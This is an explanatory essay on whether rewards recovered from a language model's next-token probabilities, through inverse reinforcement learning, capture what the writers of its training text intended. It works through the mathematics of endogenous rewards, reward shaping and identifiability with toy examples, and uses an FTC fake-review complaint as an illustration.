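# Whether rewards inferred from next-token prediction on human text reflect what its writers intended

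## What it means to infer a reward from text

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train large models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. With a short mathematical argument, researchers can also interpret a trained model as evidence of a *reward*, a numerical score that the people who wrote the text were, in effect, trying to maximise. Working out whose score this is, and whether it matches anything the writers wanted, involves machine learning, linguistics and the philosophy of language.

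Product reviews are a useful place to start because records occasionally show what the reviewers intended. *In the Matter of Sunday Riley Modern Skincare, LLC*, a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, alleges that in August 2017 an account manager at the skincare company wrote to colleagues about a new acne mask on sale at Sephora, a chain of beauty stores. The manager asked everyone for at least three reviews within the week and listed points to cover: the cooling feel, the green colour, and acne gone after a couple of uses. The complaint also alleges that a year earlier the chief executive told staff to invent personas, hide their location and "Always leave 5 stars". The FTC closed the case in October 2019 without a penalty (Fortune, 2019), and the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations (JURIST, *Skincare company settles with FTC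 over fake product reviews*, 2019).

Suppose one such review read, *I've had acne for years and this mask actually works.* (This example is invented, because the complaint prints the instructions but not the reviews.) Training a model on it, along with millions of sincere reviews, slightly raises the probability the model gives to "works" after "this mask actually". The model may have learned that the writer wanted readers to *think* she liked the mask, which is true and which her words show. It may also have learned that she did like it, which could be false, since she may never have tried it. She may also have wanted higher sales, or to stay on good terms with her boss, but the sentence mentions neither.

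### How a model comes to predict text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain prediction in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "so long and thanks for". A good model should give "all" a high probability of coming next and "of" a low one. The model actually predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In their example with a four-word vocabulary, logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

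*Next-token prediction* trains a model by penalizing it at each position in the *corpus*, the whole body of training text. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the corpus continues with "all", the penalty is about 0.8; if it continues with "that", about 2.5. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. The penalty does not depend on who wrote the sentence, whether it was true or what it was for, so anything a model learns about writers, it learns because it helps to predict their words.

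Dividing every logit by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax makes the distribution sharper or flatter. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 10 it falls to 0.27, only slightly above the probabilities of the other three words.

A model that has had only this training on a large corpus is a *base model*. Developers usually train it further in two stages. In instruction tuning, they continue next-token prediction on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, they show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a separate *reward model* to score new responses accordingly. In the usual formula, given in *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where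 R is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores.

A reward learned from human preferences comes from particular people who looked at particular responses and said which they preferred. They may have been careless or unrepresentative, but we can at least ask who they were.

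### Reading behaviour backwards

That final adjustment is a case of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. A *reward* scores one action, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole response. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the old text with that token added. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, finds that all of these components are specified except the reward, which somebody has to construct from data.

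*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward by working backwards from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. People do something similar all the time. If a lodger starts making coffee at ten to eight every morning, the rest of the house will conclude that she wants coffee at eight, though she has never said so.

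Calculating that guess requires an assumption about how a person's wishes lead to actions. A common one, the *maximum-entropy assumption*, is that a person chooses a response with probability proportional to e^(return/temperature). Here, temperature measures how erratically the person chooses. An option worth one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At a very high temperature, the person's choices hardly depend on the reward. The formula has the same form as softmax, which lets Li and colleagues compute a reward, which they call the *endogenous reward*, from a model's own logits.

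But writing about coffee differs from making it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that it is much easier to say you would like coffee every morning at eight than to demonstrate the wish by making it several days running. The lodger's acts are steps towards coffee, so a reward inferred from them is at least about coffee. When somebody writes "please make me coffee at eight", the acts are the words. In the formal picture above, every situation is a string of tokens rather than a state of the kitchen. A reward recovered from such data can score "eight" as a good continuation of "please make me coffee at", but the mathematics does not supply the further inference that someone wants coffee.

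Whether it matters that an inferred reward differs from the demonstrator's intentions depends on what the reward is for. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards both to model how humans and animals learn and to equip an artificial agent to do well at some task. Driving is an example of such a task. Abbeel and Ng chose it in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because a driver balances several aims at once and it is hard to write down exactly how. An engineer copying a driver can use a reward that is wrong about the driver. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's true intentions as long as they help with the imitation.

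Several recent engineering proposals would use inferred rewards to train or improve language models, which is the practical reason to care whether those rewards reflect what writers intended. Li and colleagues suggest that a reward drawn from the language model itself could replace the stage that trains a reward model on human comparisons, which they describe as slow and expensive to collect. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proposes recovering a reward for each token from a model already tuned on demonstrations, then using that reward to train the same model further. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses a similar idea to improve a model's reasoning, and describes logits as a proxy for "the underlying reward structure of natural language".

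It is not obvious what that last phrase could refer to, since a language has no wishes and its speakers have conflicting ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, identifies the assumption behind Li and colleagues' argument, which is that the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by an expert. This seems fine for a worked solution to an equation, but for the acne review it depends on what the task was. The review may be worthless as a demonstration of how to tell shoppers how the mask performs, even if the cosmetics company's staff were very good at selling it. Training on the recovered reward instead of human comparisons replaces a known group of judges with whoever wrote the corpus, whatever they were trying to do.

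### Three things called intention

"What the writer intended" can mean at least three things, and arguments about language models slide between them.

A writer's *communicative intention* is what she wants a reader to understand or do. Her *motive* is why she wrote. Her *desires* are about how she wants the world to be, including the parts the text is about. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, borrows a scheme from philosophy that helps distinguish these. In this scheme, an agent has beliefs about the present state of the world, and it has desires, which rank possible future states. The agent forms intentions from its beliefs and desires. Some of these intentions are communicative, which means the agent intends to give other people information so that they will act in ways that serve its desires. The scheme doesn't include motive as a separate category, but a motive can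 be described as a desire plus a belief that this piece of writing would serve it.

In a plain request, the writer's message, motive and desired outcome agree. Someone who writes "please shut the window" wants the reader to understand the request, writes because he is cold, and wants the window shut. If all text were like this, it would be fairly easy to infer a writer's wish about the world from a reward on words.

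A novelist might give her villain a speech about poisoning an uncle for his money. She wants readers to understand that the villain means it, and probably to feel some dread. She writes the speech because she has a book to finish, and she disapproves of poisoning in real life. The villain's wishes still help to predict the next line. A careful reader guessing how the speech continues would reason from his greed and hardly at all from her opinions, so the goal most visible in the text is that of a fictional character.

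Quoted words can serve the different aims of two people. Suppose a reporter writes that the minister said "this tax must go". The minister chose those words because he wants the tax gone. The reporter repeated them to tell readers what the minister said, and may privately think the tax should double. A corpus stores the text as one string, and the quotation marks are the only hint that two people with different aims chose the words.

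A liar still intends to communicate what his sentence says. Suppose a tenant who has posted nothing writes to his landlord that the cheque is in the post. The landlord understands the sentence, and the tenant wants him to believe it, but the tenant does not believe it himself. He writes it to gain a week, because he wants to keep the flat. Inverse reinforcement learning can still model his choice of words, since he may have picked the best available sentence for his purpose. But his preference for writing the sentence does not show that he believes it or wants it to be true.

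If the allegations are right, the acne review is a lie of this sort, and the motive came from the writer's employer. In a clearer case of writing for hire, the FTC alleged that the seller of a weight-loss supplement paid a website to write and post reviews on Amazon. The seller wanted a five-star rating, while whoever typed the reviews presumably wanted the fee and need not have cared whether the supplement sold. To ask what "the writer" wanted, we first have to choose between the seller and the person who typed the reviews.

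### The steps of the inference

Getting from a corpus to what somebody intended takes four steps. They can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

1. From text to probabilities. The model has to have learned how people in fact write, and the corpus has to contain the people one is interested in. Surveys of what existing corpora hold are relevant, as are experiments that change the training text and measure what changes in the model.

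2. From probabilities to a reward. Given the maximum-entropy assumption, or something like it, this is mathematics. Derivations establish that a reward can be computed. Impossibility results concern *identifiability*, that is, whether unlimited data of the same kind would settle which reward is the true one. If two rewards predict exactly the same text, collecting more of that text cannot separate them.

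3. From the reward to somebody's preference. The formula returns a number whether or not any single person would rank texts that way, and a corpus by millions of people yields one *pooled reward* for all of them. Comparisons with human judgements test whether the reward ranks responses as people do, with the catch that the people judging are seldom the people who wrote. Training a model to maximise the reward is a harsher test, because it can push the model towards text unlike anything in the corpus, where a score that agreed with people on ordinary examples may stop agreeing.

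4. From preference to intention. Suppose one knew for certain that a given writer prefers this sentence to that one. Her reason would still be open, as the novelist and the tenant show. Closing the gap takes a theory of what people are doing when they write, and linguists have models of writers' purposes that one can test on real text. Andreas calls his own scheme a simplification, and notes that corpora also contain text written with no particular communicative intention and text from automated processes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is blunter about the general problem: a full account of how human preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

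A model might also hold information about writers' intentions that the reward computed from its probabilities does not reflect. A researcher could extract this information from the model's internal state or bring it out with a suitable prompt. For example, a model might be able to tell bought reviews from sincere ones very reliably. If bought reviews were common in its corpus, it would still have to give their phrases high probability in order to predict well, and a reward computed from those probabilities would score the phrases highly. Evidence that a model can recognise bought reviews is therefore not evidence that its reward scores them lower.

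## How a reward is read from a language model's probabilities

Li and colleagues argue that training a model on next-token prediction also solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem, even if its developers did not intend it to. Anyone with access to the model's logits can compute a reward from them without further training or human comparisons. The proof uses only logarithms and rearranged sums, and it reduces the recovered reward to the probability of the text under the model.

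### Writing as a series of choices

In their proof, Li and colleagues treat a response as a series of choices, one token at a time. Let s be the text so far, including the prompt, a the next token, and s′ the text with a added. Together, s and a completely determine s′. For example, adding "works" to "this mask actually" always produces "this mask actually works". Li and colleagues give every response the same length of H tokens, padding short ones with blanks, and assume that each token earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1.

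A sensible writer doesn't pick each token for its own reward, because a dull opening word may lead to a very good sentence. Two further quantities take the future into account. Q(s, a) is the reward for writing a now plus the value of the situation that follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s), the *soft value*, measures how good it is to be in situation s with the choice of next token still open:

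V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, α is the temperature from the maximum-entropy assumption, and V is zero once the response is over. If a writer has just two tokens to choose from and each has a Q of 1, the soft value is 1.07 at α = 0.1 and 1.69 at α = 1. So it is roughly the best Q on offer plus a bonus for having several good options, and the bonus grows with the temperature. (Several formulas in Li and colleagues' paper have the division by α outside the exponential, which is harmless at α = 1 and wrong otherwise. *LC-ERD* prints the version above.)

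Under the maximum-entropy assumption, the writer's policy π picks each token with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). This is the softmax function applied to Q/α. Taking logarithms gives

α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

so the log-probability of a token measures how far its Q falls short of the soft value.

### Running the calculation backwards

So far we have started with a reward and derived a policy from it. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts with the texts and searches for a reward. For each candidate reward, it finds the policy that scores best, with a bonus for unpredictability. It then looks for the reward under which the corpus does as well as possible relative to that policy. Li and colleagues compare this with training an ordinary reward model, which widens the gap between one preferred response and one rejected response, whereas here the gap is between the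 whole corpus and the best-scoring policy.

Playing the contest literally is slow, because every new reward calls for training a new rival. *IQ-Learn* (2021), which introduced the method called inverse soft Q-learning, avoids the inner round of training. It proves that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q and each Q to exactly one reward. One can therefore search for the best Q and work out the reward at the end, by turning round the equation for Q:

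r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

The rival's best score, bonus included, equals the soft value of the prompt, V(s₁). For a response of three tokens in the corpus, the quantity to maximise is the response's return minus that score:

[Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₂)] + [Q(s₂, a₂) − V(s₃)] + Q(s₃, a₃) − V(s₁)

Now move each V so that it stands beside the Q of the same situation:

[Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₁)] + [Q(s₂, a₂) − V(s₂)] + [Q(s₃, a₃) − V(s₃)]

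Each bracket is α times the log-probability of the token the writer wrote, so the sum is α times the log-probability of the whole response. The total over the corpus is −α times the training penalty that next-token prediction minimises. The two problems therefore have the same solutions. A language model computes its probabilities by applying softmax to logits, so once it has reached the lowest possible penalty, its logits can serve as Q.

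*Beyond Imitation*, from researchers at Monash University, gives a parallel proof for models tuned on demonstrations and describes Li and colleagues' paper as concurrent work. It states more explicitly that late tokens must count as much as early ones and that the contest must not include an extra penalty on the size of the rewards. Both conditions matter when someone tries to use the rewards of single tokens.

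### What the return measures

Putting the logits in place of Q gives the endogenous reward of one token:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a whole response, every soft value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. These cancel, the last one is zero, and this remains:

return = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out when comparing responses. The endogenous reward therefore ranks the responses to a prompt only by how probable they are under the model. Li and colleagues accept this reading, noting that a response that occurs often in the training data will have a higher likelihood under the model and hence a higher reward.

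In a toy example with α = 1, a model writes two tokens. The first is "a" with probability 0.8 or "b" with probability 0.2. After "a", the second is "c" or "d" with probability 0.5 each. After "b", it is "c" with probability 0.9 or "d" with probability 0.1. The response "ac" then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and "bc" has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Their log-probabilities are −0.92 and −1.71, which differ by 0.80 before rounding. Applying σ, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability of preference, gives a probability of 0.69 that "ac" is preferred to "bc".

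At α = 1, the implied preference for one response over another is always the first response's share of their combined frequency, so the same 0.69 can be calculated more directly as 0.40/(0.40 + 0.18). If one wording of the acne review is four times as common as another, the reward implies that people would prefer the more common wording in 80% of comparisons. The result does not depend on who wrote either wording or why.

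At other temperatures, each frequency is raised to the power α. With α = 2, the same two responses give 0.40²/(0.40² + 0.18²), or 0.83. A higher temperature means that writers choose more erratically, so even a modest difference in how often they write two things implies a large difference in reward. The text alone is not enough to determine how erratic they were, so somebody has to choose α. Li and colleagues ran their reward experiments with sampling temperatures of 1.

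The identity also tends to give longer texts lower rewards, because a log-probability is never above zero and each extra token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Ten tokens with a probability of one half each add up to −6.9, and twenty such tokens add up to −13.9. A thorough answer can therefore receive a lower reward than a curt one simply because it is longer. *Beyond Imitation* points out that maximising this sum favours short outputs, and proves that under some conditions the best policy is to stop immediately.

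Li and colleagues also say that an existing technique is a special case of their formula. In this technique, a developer puts a question and an answer in the prompt, adds "Is the answer correct?", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. On their account, "Yes" is a one-token response, so its reward is its log-probability. The match is inexact because Li and colleagues leave out V(prompt), which cancels only between responses to the same prompt. Here each answer is part of a different prompt, so V(prompt) can differ between answers.

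The technique also measures what tends to follow a question about whether an answer is correct, rather than how often people write such an answer.

### The rewards of single tokens

The model's probabilities determine the difference in return between two responses, but not how each return divides among the tokens. Suppose the toy model's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities. Then all the soft values are zero, and each token's reward is its log-probability. Adding 5 to both logits after "a" leaves every probability the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it raises the soft value of the situation after "a" from 0 to 5.

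| | Reward with the original logits | Reward after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a" as first token | −0.223 | −5.223 |
| "c" after "a" | −0.693 | 4.307 |
| **Return of "ac"** | **−0.916** | **−0.916** |
| "b" as first token | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| "c" after "b" | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| **Return of "bc"** | **−1.715** | **−1.715** |

The two returns stay the same, but "a" used to score higher than "b" as a first token and now scores much lower. The text hasn't changed, and both sets of logits give the same training loss. In a real model, the level of the logits at each point depends on how training happened to go, so it is risky to read a low reward on one token as a sign that writers disliked that token.

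Li and colleagues did not use the plain sum in their experiments. They gave later tokens less weight, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence later ones. For one benchmark and for their training experiment, they multiplied the weight by 0.95 at each token, which leaves the hundredth token with about 0.6% of the weight of the first. For the other benchmark, they multiplied it by 0.93 down to a minimum of 0.03, which it reaches at about the fiftieth token.

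When the weights are unequal, the soft values no longer cancel. At a weight of 0.95, the toy model's "ac" scores −0.88 with the original logits and −1.13 after 5 is added. Adding 20 instead lowers the score to −1.88, below the −1.71 of "bc", which reverses the ranking. The log-probability identity is exact for the plain sum, but the benchmark scores are for a related quantity that depends partly on the level of the logits.

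An earlier version of the mathematics contained a term that would have fixed the level. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on better ways to tune models on demonstrations, rewrote inverse soft Q-learning as ordinary next-token likelihood plus a second term, weighted by λ. The second term penalises the square of log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′), which is the token's reward at a temperature of 1. For "ac", the squares add up to about 0.5 with the original logits and about 46 after adding 5, so training with this term would push strongly towards the original logits. Setting λ to zero gives back plain likelihood training, where logits from ordinary next-token prediction solve the problem and the level is free.

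Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the extracted rewards correlated with task performance. They tuned models to summarise posts, translate from English to German and solve school mathematics problems, and compared the total reward of each output with the usual score for the task, such as overlap with a reference summary. Rewards from likelihood training alone had rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with these scores. With the second term included, the correlations ranged from 0.17 for mathematics to 0.65 for summaries.

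I would hesitate to read the near-zero figures as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who published later and tested something different.

The correlations appear to pool outputs for many prompts, so the V(prompt) constants, which cancel only when comparing outputs for the same prompt, would have added noise. The method with the second term also had an advantage because it was trained on some of the model's own outputs.

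### Any language model has such a reward

Li and colleagues present the reward as a discovery about models trained on next-token prediction, but part of their result holds for any language model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *From r to Q* that a language model's logits are the optimal Q-function for some reward on tokens, which is true even of an untrained model with random weights. They add that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved, and that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Next-token training connects the reward to people by pulling the model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which people write things.

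Rafailov and colleagues came to this from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. Because a model's logits stand for a reward, they wanted to tune the model so that this reward agrees with human preferences. Li and colleagues take much the same fact as a reason to skip the human comparisons.

The rewards also differ in form. In preference optimisation, the reward of a response depends on the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under a *reference model*, usually the same model before the tuning. Doubling a response's probability adds 0.69 times a scaling constant to its reward, however common the response was to begin with. The endogenous reward has no reference model, so a stock phrase such as "works like a charm" gets a higher reward for being common, which it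 would not get in preference optimisation.

*Beyond Imitation* reintroduces a reference model, partly to counter the bias towards short outputs. Its reward for a token is the log-probability under the fully tuned model minus the log-probability under a copy saved halfway through the tuning. In one illustration, the researchers changed the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay. The altered digit received a low reward, while most other tokens kept about the same reward as before. This is encouraging, but it is a single example from arithmetic, where a wrong digit is also an unlikely one.

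*LC-ERD* describes the endogenous reward as mainly a measure of statistical likelihood, not of sound deduction, and adds a correction based on agreement among several of the model's own successful solutions. Combining its formulas cancels the soft values and reduces the endogenous reward to α log π(a | s).

### How close the recovered preferences come

A real model only approximates the frequencies in human writing, so Li and colleagues ask how much this matters. They suppose that a single expert with a true reward r* wrote the text, choosing her words as the maximum-entropy assumption describes. They acknowledge that even someone who knew her probabilities exactly could not recover r*, since many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Their first theorem is therefore about preferences between two responses to the same prompt.

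Theorem 1 states that the preference probability computed from the model differs from the expert's by at most αHε/2, where ε is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token after any text. Each response has H tokens, so its log-probability is off by at most Hε, and the difference between two returns is off by at most 2αHε. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the preference probability is off by at most αHε/2.

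For the toy model, with H = 2 and α = 1, an ε of 0.1 limits the error to 0.1, so a computed preference of 0.69 would mean a true one between 0.59 and 0.79. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem is informative only when ε is below 2/(αH), which shrinks as responses get longer. For a response of 500 tokens at α = 1, this threshold is 0.004, so every probability the model gives must be within about 0.4% of the expert's. Errors may partly cancel in practice, and the computed preference may be much more accurate than this limit implies, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

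The definition of ε is also very strict. It takes the worst error over all possible texts, while next-token training lowers an average over the texts in the corpus. Suppose the expert would write some odd token one time in a million and the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. This mistake barely affects training, because it raises the penalty on the other tokens by only about 0.0001. But the gap in log-probability is 4.6, which is enough by itself that the theorem guarantees nothing, even for the two-token responses of the toy model.

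Most possible texts appear in no corpus. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that the number of possible texts grows as the vocabulary size to the power H, where H is the text's length in tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Li and colleagues do not estimate ε for any model, and the theorem does not establish how much training text would make it small.

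Theorem 2 bounds how far a model's average return under r* falls short of the expert's, before and after further training by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. The shortfall is at most of the order of H²ε before this training and Hε after it. The square comes from compounding errors. After one odd token, the model is continuing a text unlike any the expert would have written, so its next prediction may be worse. With H = 100, ε = 0.001 and α = 1, the constants in the proof give limits of about 7.1 before the training and 0.2 after it, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

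Both results are upper bounds on the error, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The second also applies to a policy that maximises the reward with no bonus for unpredictability, and such a policy always produces a most probable response. In the toy model, it writes only "ac" or "ad" and never "bc", which the expert writes 18% of the time. Even if the original model copied the expert perfectly, the new policy would get a higher average return than she does (−0.92 against −1.12), because it would write only her most probable responses. Theorem 2 limits how far the average return under r* can fall, but a policy can score well on that measure while writing quite unlike the expert.

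A further difficulty is that the proof of Theorem 2 limits each token's reward to between 0 and 1. For the last token of a response, Q equals the reward, so at α = 1 the most probable last token could be at most 2.7 times as probable as the least probable one. In real text, the ratio is far larger. To allow a ratio of a million, α would have to be about 0.07 or lower, and at 0.07 the toy model's preference for "ac" over "bc" falls from 0.69 to 0.51, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

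Any claim about what writers wanted depends most on the assumption about the expert, which is hard to violate. Any source of text that gives every token some chance is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for the reward α log π(a | s). For example, a file could record the rolls of a loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time. At α = 1, the recovered reward is −0.69 for a six and −2.30 for a one, and the implied probability of preferring a six to a one is 0.83. A model trained on enough rolls would satisfy Theorem 1 with a very small ε, so it would recover this preference accurately even though nobody preferred any number.

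The theorems can therefore hold even when r* is not what any person wanted. If several writers want different things, a single r* still fits their combined text, and nothing in the mathematics shows that it matches none of their goals. The expert also need not be human. *Beyond Imitation* tuned its models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public dataset that includes demonstrations written by other language models.

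## Why the same text fits many different rewards

Suppose a single writer produced an endless corpus and the model has learned her probabilities exactly. If she chooses words as the maximum-entropy assumption describes, Li and colleagues' first theorem guarantees the right preference probabilities between responses to the same prompt. But many different rewards would still fit her text equally well, and some of their differences bear directly on what she wanted.

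In 2000, Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and acknowledged that several rewards can explain the same optimal behaviour, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts. For example, if the reward is zero for everything, no choice is better than any other, so all behaviour is optimal. The maximum-entropy assumption rules out this reward but leaves many others. Under that assumption, a writer with nothing to gain would use every token in the vocabulary equally often, which people don't do.

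### Shaping

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit a 1999 paper by Ng and others with the best-known way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour, *potential-based shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s), the *potential*, for each situation s, with zero for finished texts. Then change the reward of each token as follows:

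R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount*, the factor a reward is multiplied by for each step it lies in the future. In Li and colleagues' proof it is 1, so shaping adds Φ(s′) when the writer arrives in a situation and subtracts it when the writer leaves. Over a whole response, these terms cancel except for −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Differences in return between those responses therefore don't change, and neither do their probabilities. Adding 5 to the toy model's logits after "a" was an example of shaping, with a potential of −5 in that situation.

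A writer who enjoys each phrase as she types it can produce the same text as one who cares only about the finished sentence. Reward shaping can also raise the return of every response to one prompt by the same amount without changing the returns for another prompt. If a reviewer loves writing about skincare and hates writing to her landlord, a reward that reverses those preferences would fit her reviews and letters just as well.

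Skalse and colleagues prove that when the temperature is known, two rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping and *S′-redistribution*, which shifts reward among the situations that might follow an action while keeping the average the same. In text, a token leads to only one next situation, so redistribution can alter only the rewards for transitions that never happen. Shaping is therefore the only source of ambiguity for texts the writer could produce.

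All the rewards that fit her text rank policies in the same order, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the ambiguity unproblematic, provided that people use the reward in the setting where they learned it and the behavioural assumption is true.

Changing the discount breaks the first condition. The same paper proves that, for any two different discounts, however close, some rewards that fit the same behaviour under one discount disagree as much as two rewards can under the other. The proof excludes only environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Li and colleagues give later tokens less weight, which is a change of this type, and the toy model's reversed ranking is a small example of the result.

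Changing the environment matters more for the question of what writers want. Suppose the reward of the lodger who writes "please make me coffee at eight" depends on whether coffee then arrives. In the formal model of text, coffee never arrives, so the corpus fits a large reward for its arrival as well as it fits a large penalty. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's consequences differ from the old one's, a reward can take any values and still fit the old behaviour. They note that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the situation that follows. Li and colleagues' reward depends only on the text so far and the next token, so it avoids this problem but cannot represent a wish for coffee.

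### Whether the recovered reward is unique

*LC-ERD* claims that language models avoid the ambiguity. It states in its appendix that two rewards with the same optimal policy must differ by a potential. It then argues that softmax fixes this potential by making the probabilities at each step add up to one, so that, of all the rewards that fit the data, the endogenous reward alone has the smallest norm (roughly, overall size).

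Each set of logits yields exactly one reward, but the text does not determine the logits. As the toy model showed, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Adding a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards can give a unique reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one smallest member if size is measured as a weighted sum of squares. But ordinary next-token training does not apply this rule, and which reward is smallest depends on the weights. The table shows four conventions applied to the toy model from the previous section, with temperature and discount both 1.

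| Convention | "a" as first token | "c" after "a" | Return of "ac" | Return of "bc" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits equal to log-probabilities | −0.22 | −0.69 | −0.92 | −1.71 | 0.80 |
| All reward on the last token | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.71 | 0.80 |
| Smallest sum of squares, every token counting equally | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Smallest sum of squares, tokens weighted by frequency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.59 | 0.80 |

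All four rewards fit the text perfectly. The last column is the same for all of them because it comes from the data, while the other columns depend on the convention. Setting the logits equal to the log-probabilities is perhaps the most natural choice, but it does not give the smallest reward on either measure. When every token counts equally, the squares of its values add up to 8.9, compared with a minimum of 3.6.

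The method in *LC-ERD* relies on more than one reward fitting the same behaviour. It corrects the endogenous reward with a potential, and *LC-ERD* says that such shaping preserves the optimal policy. At any fixed stage of training, then, the rewards before and after the correction are different but fit the same behaviour.

The choice between these rewards matters because *LC-ERD* is meant to find the step where a solution went wrong. Other information, such as the method's check on whether the final answer is correct, could still single out a useful reward.

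### How strongly the writer cares

So far we have assumed that the temperature is known, but for a real writer it isn't. A reward R at a temperature of 1 produces the same text as 10R at a temperature of 10, because the formula depends only on the return divided by the temperature.

Suppose a writer says "please" in 90% of her requests, and the requests are otherwise alike. At a temperature of 1, her return is 2.2 points higher with "please". At a temperature of 10, it is 22 points higher. She may value courtesy slightly and choose her words carefully, or value it a great deal and choose them carelessly. Seeing more of her requests would make the 90% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help show which explanation is right.

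The relative strength of two preferences is easier to infer, but only if the exponential formula is right. Say the writer uses one phrase a hundred times, a second ten times and a third once. The formula implies that she prefers the first to the second exactly as much as the second to the third, whatever the temperature. If people instead used phrases in simple proportion to how much they liked them, the first preference would be ten times as strong as the second. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about people who compare two examples of behaviour. If their mistakes follow the assumed pattern, noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how close the two options are, while perfect comparisons reveal only their order.

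### When the assumed link between wishes and words is wrong

Assuming the wrong temperature rescales the inferred reward but doesn't change how it ranks policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for the maximum-entropy model, this is the only error about the demonstrator's behaviour that always preserves the ranking. If the writer departs from the model's assumptions in any other systematic way, the inferred ranking will be wrong for at least some rewards.

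Other models tolerate more misspecification if the goal is only to infer the best behaviour correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks three models by this standard. The model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification, the maximum-entropy model tolerates more, and a related model called *Boltzmann rationality* tolerates the most. A Boltzmann-rational writer chooses each word with some noise, but judges it by how well the text could go if she made no mistakes afterwards. With this model, the best behaviour can be recovered from any demonstrator who might take any action but takes the best one most often.

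Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves that, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, two nearly identical patterns of behaviour can come from opposite rewards. This is less serious than it sounds, because the proof uses rewards very close to zero. For example, if a writer uses "while" 50.1% of the time and "whilst" 49.9%, a slight error in the estimate makes her seem to prefer "whilst", but her real preference is very weak. The paper suggests setting such rewards aside.

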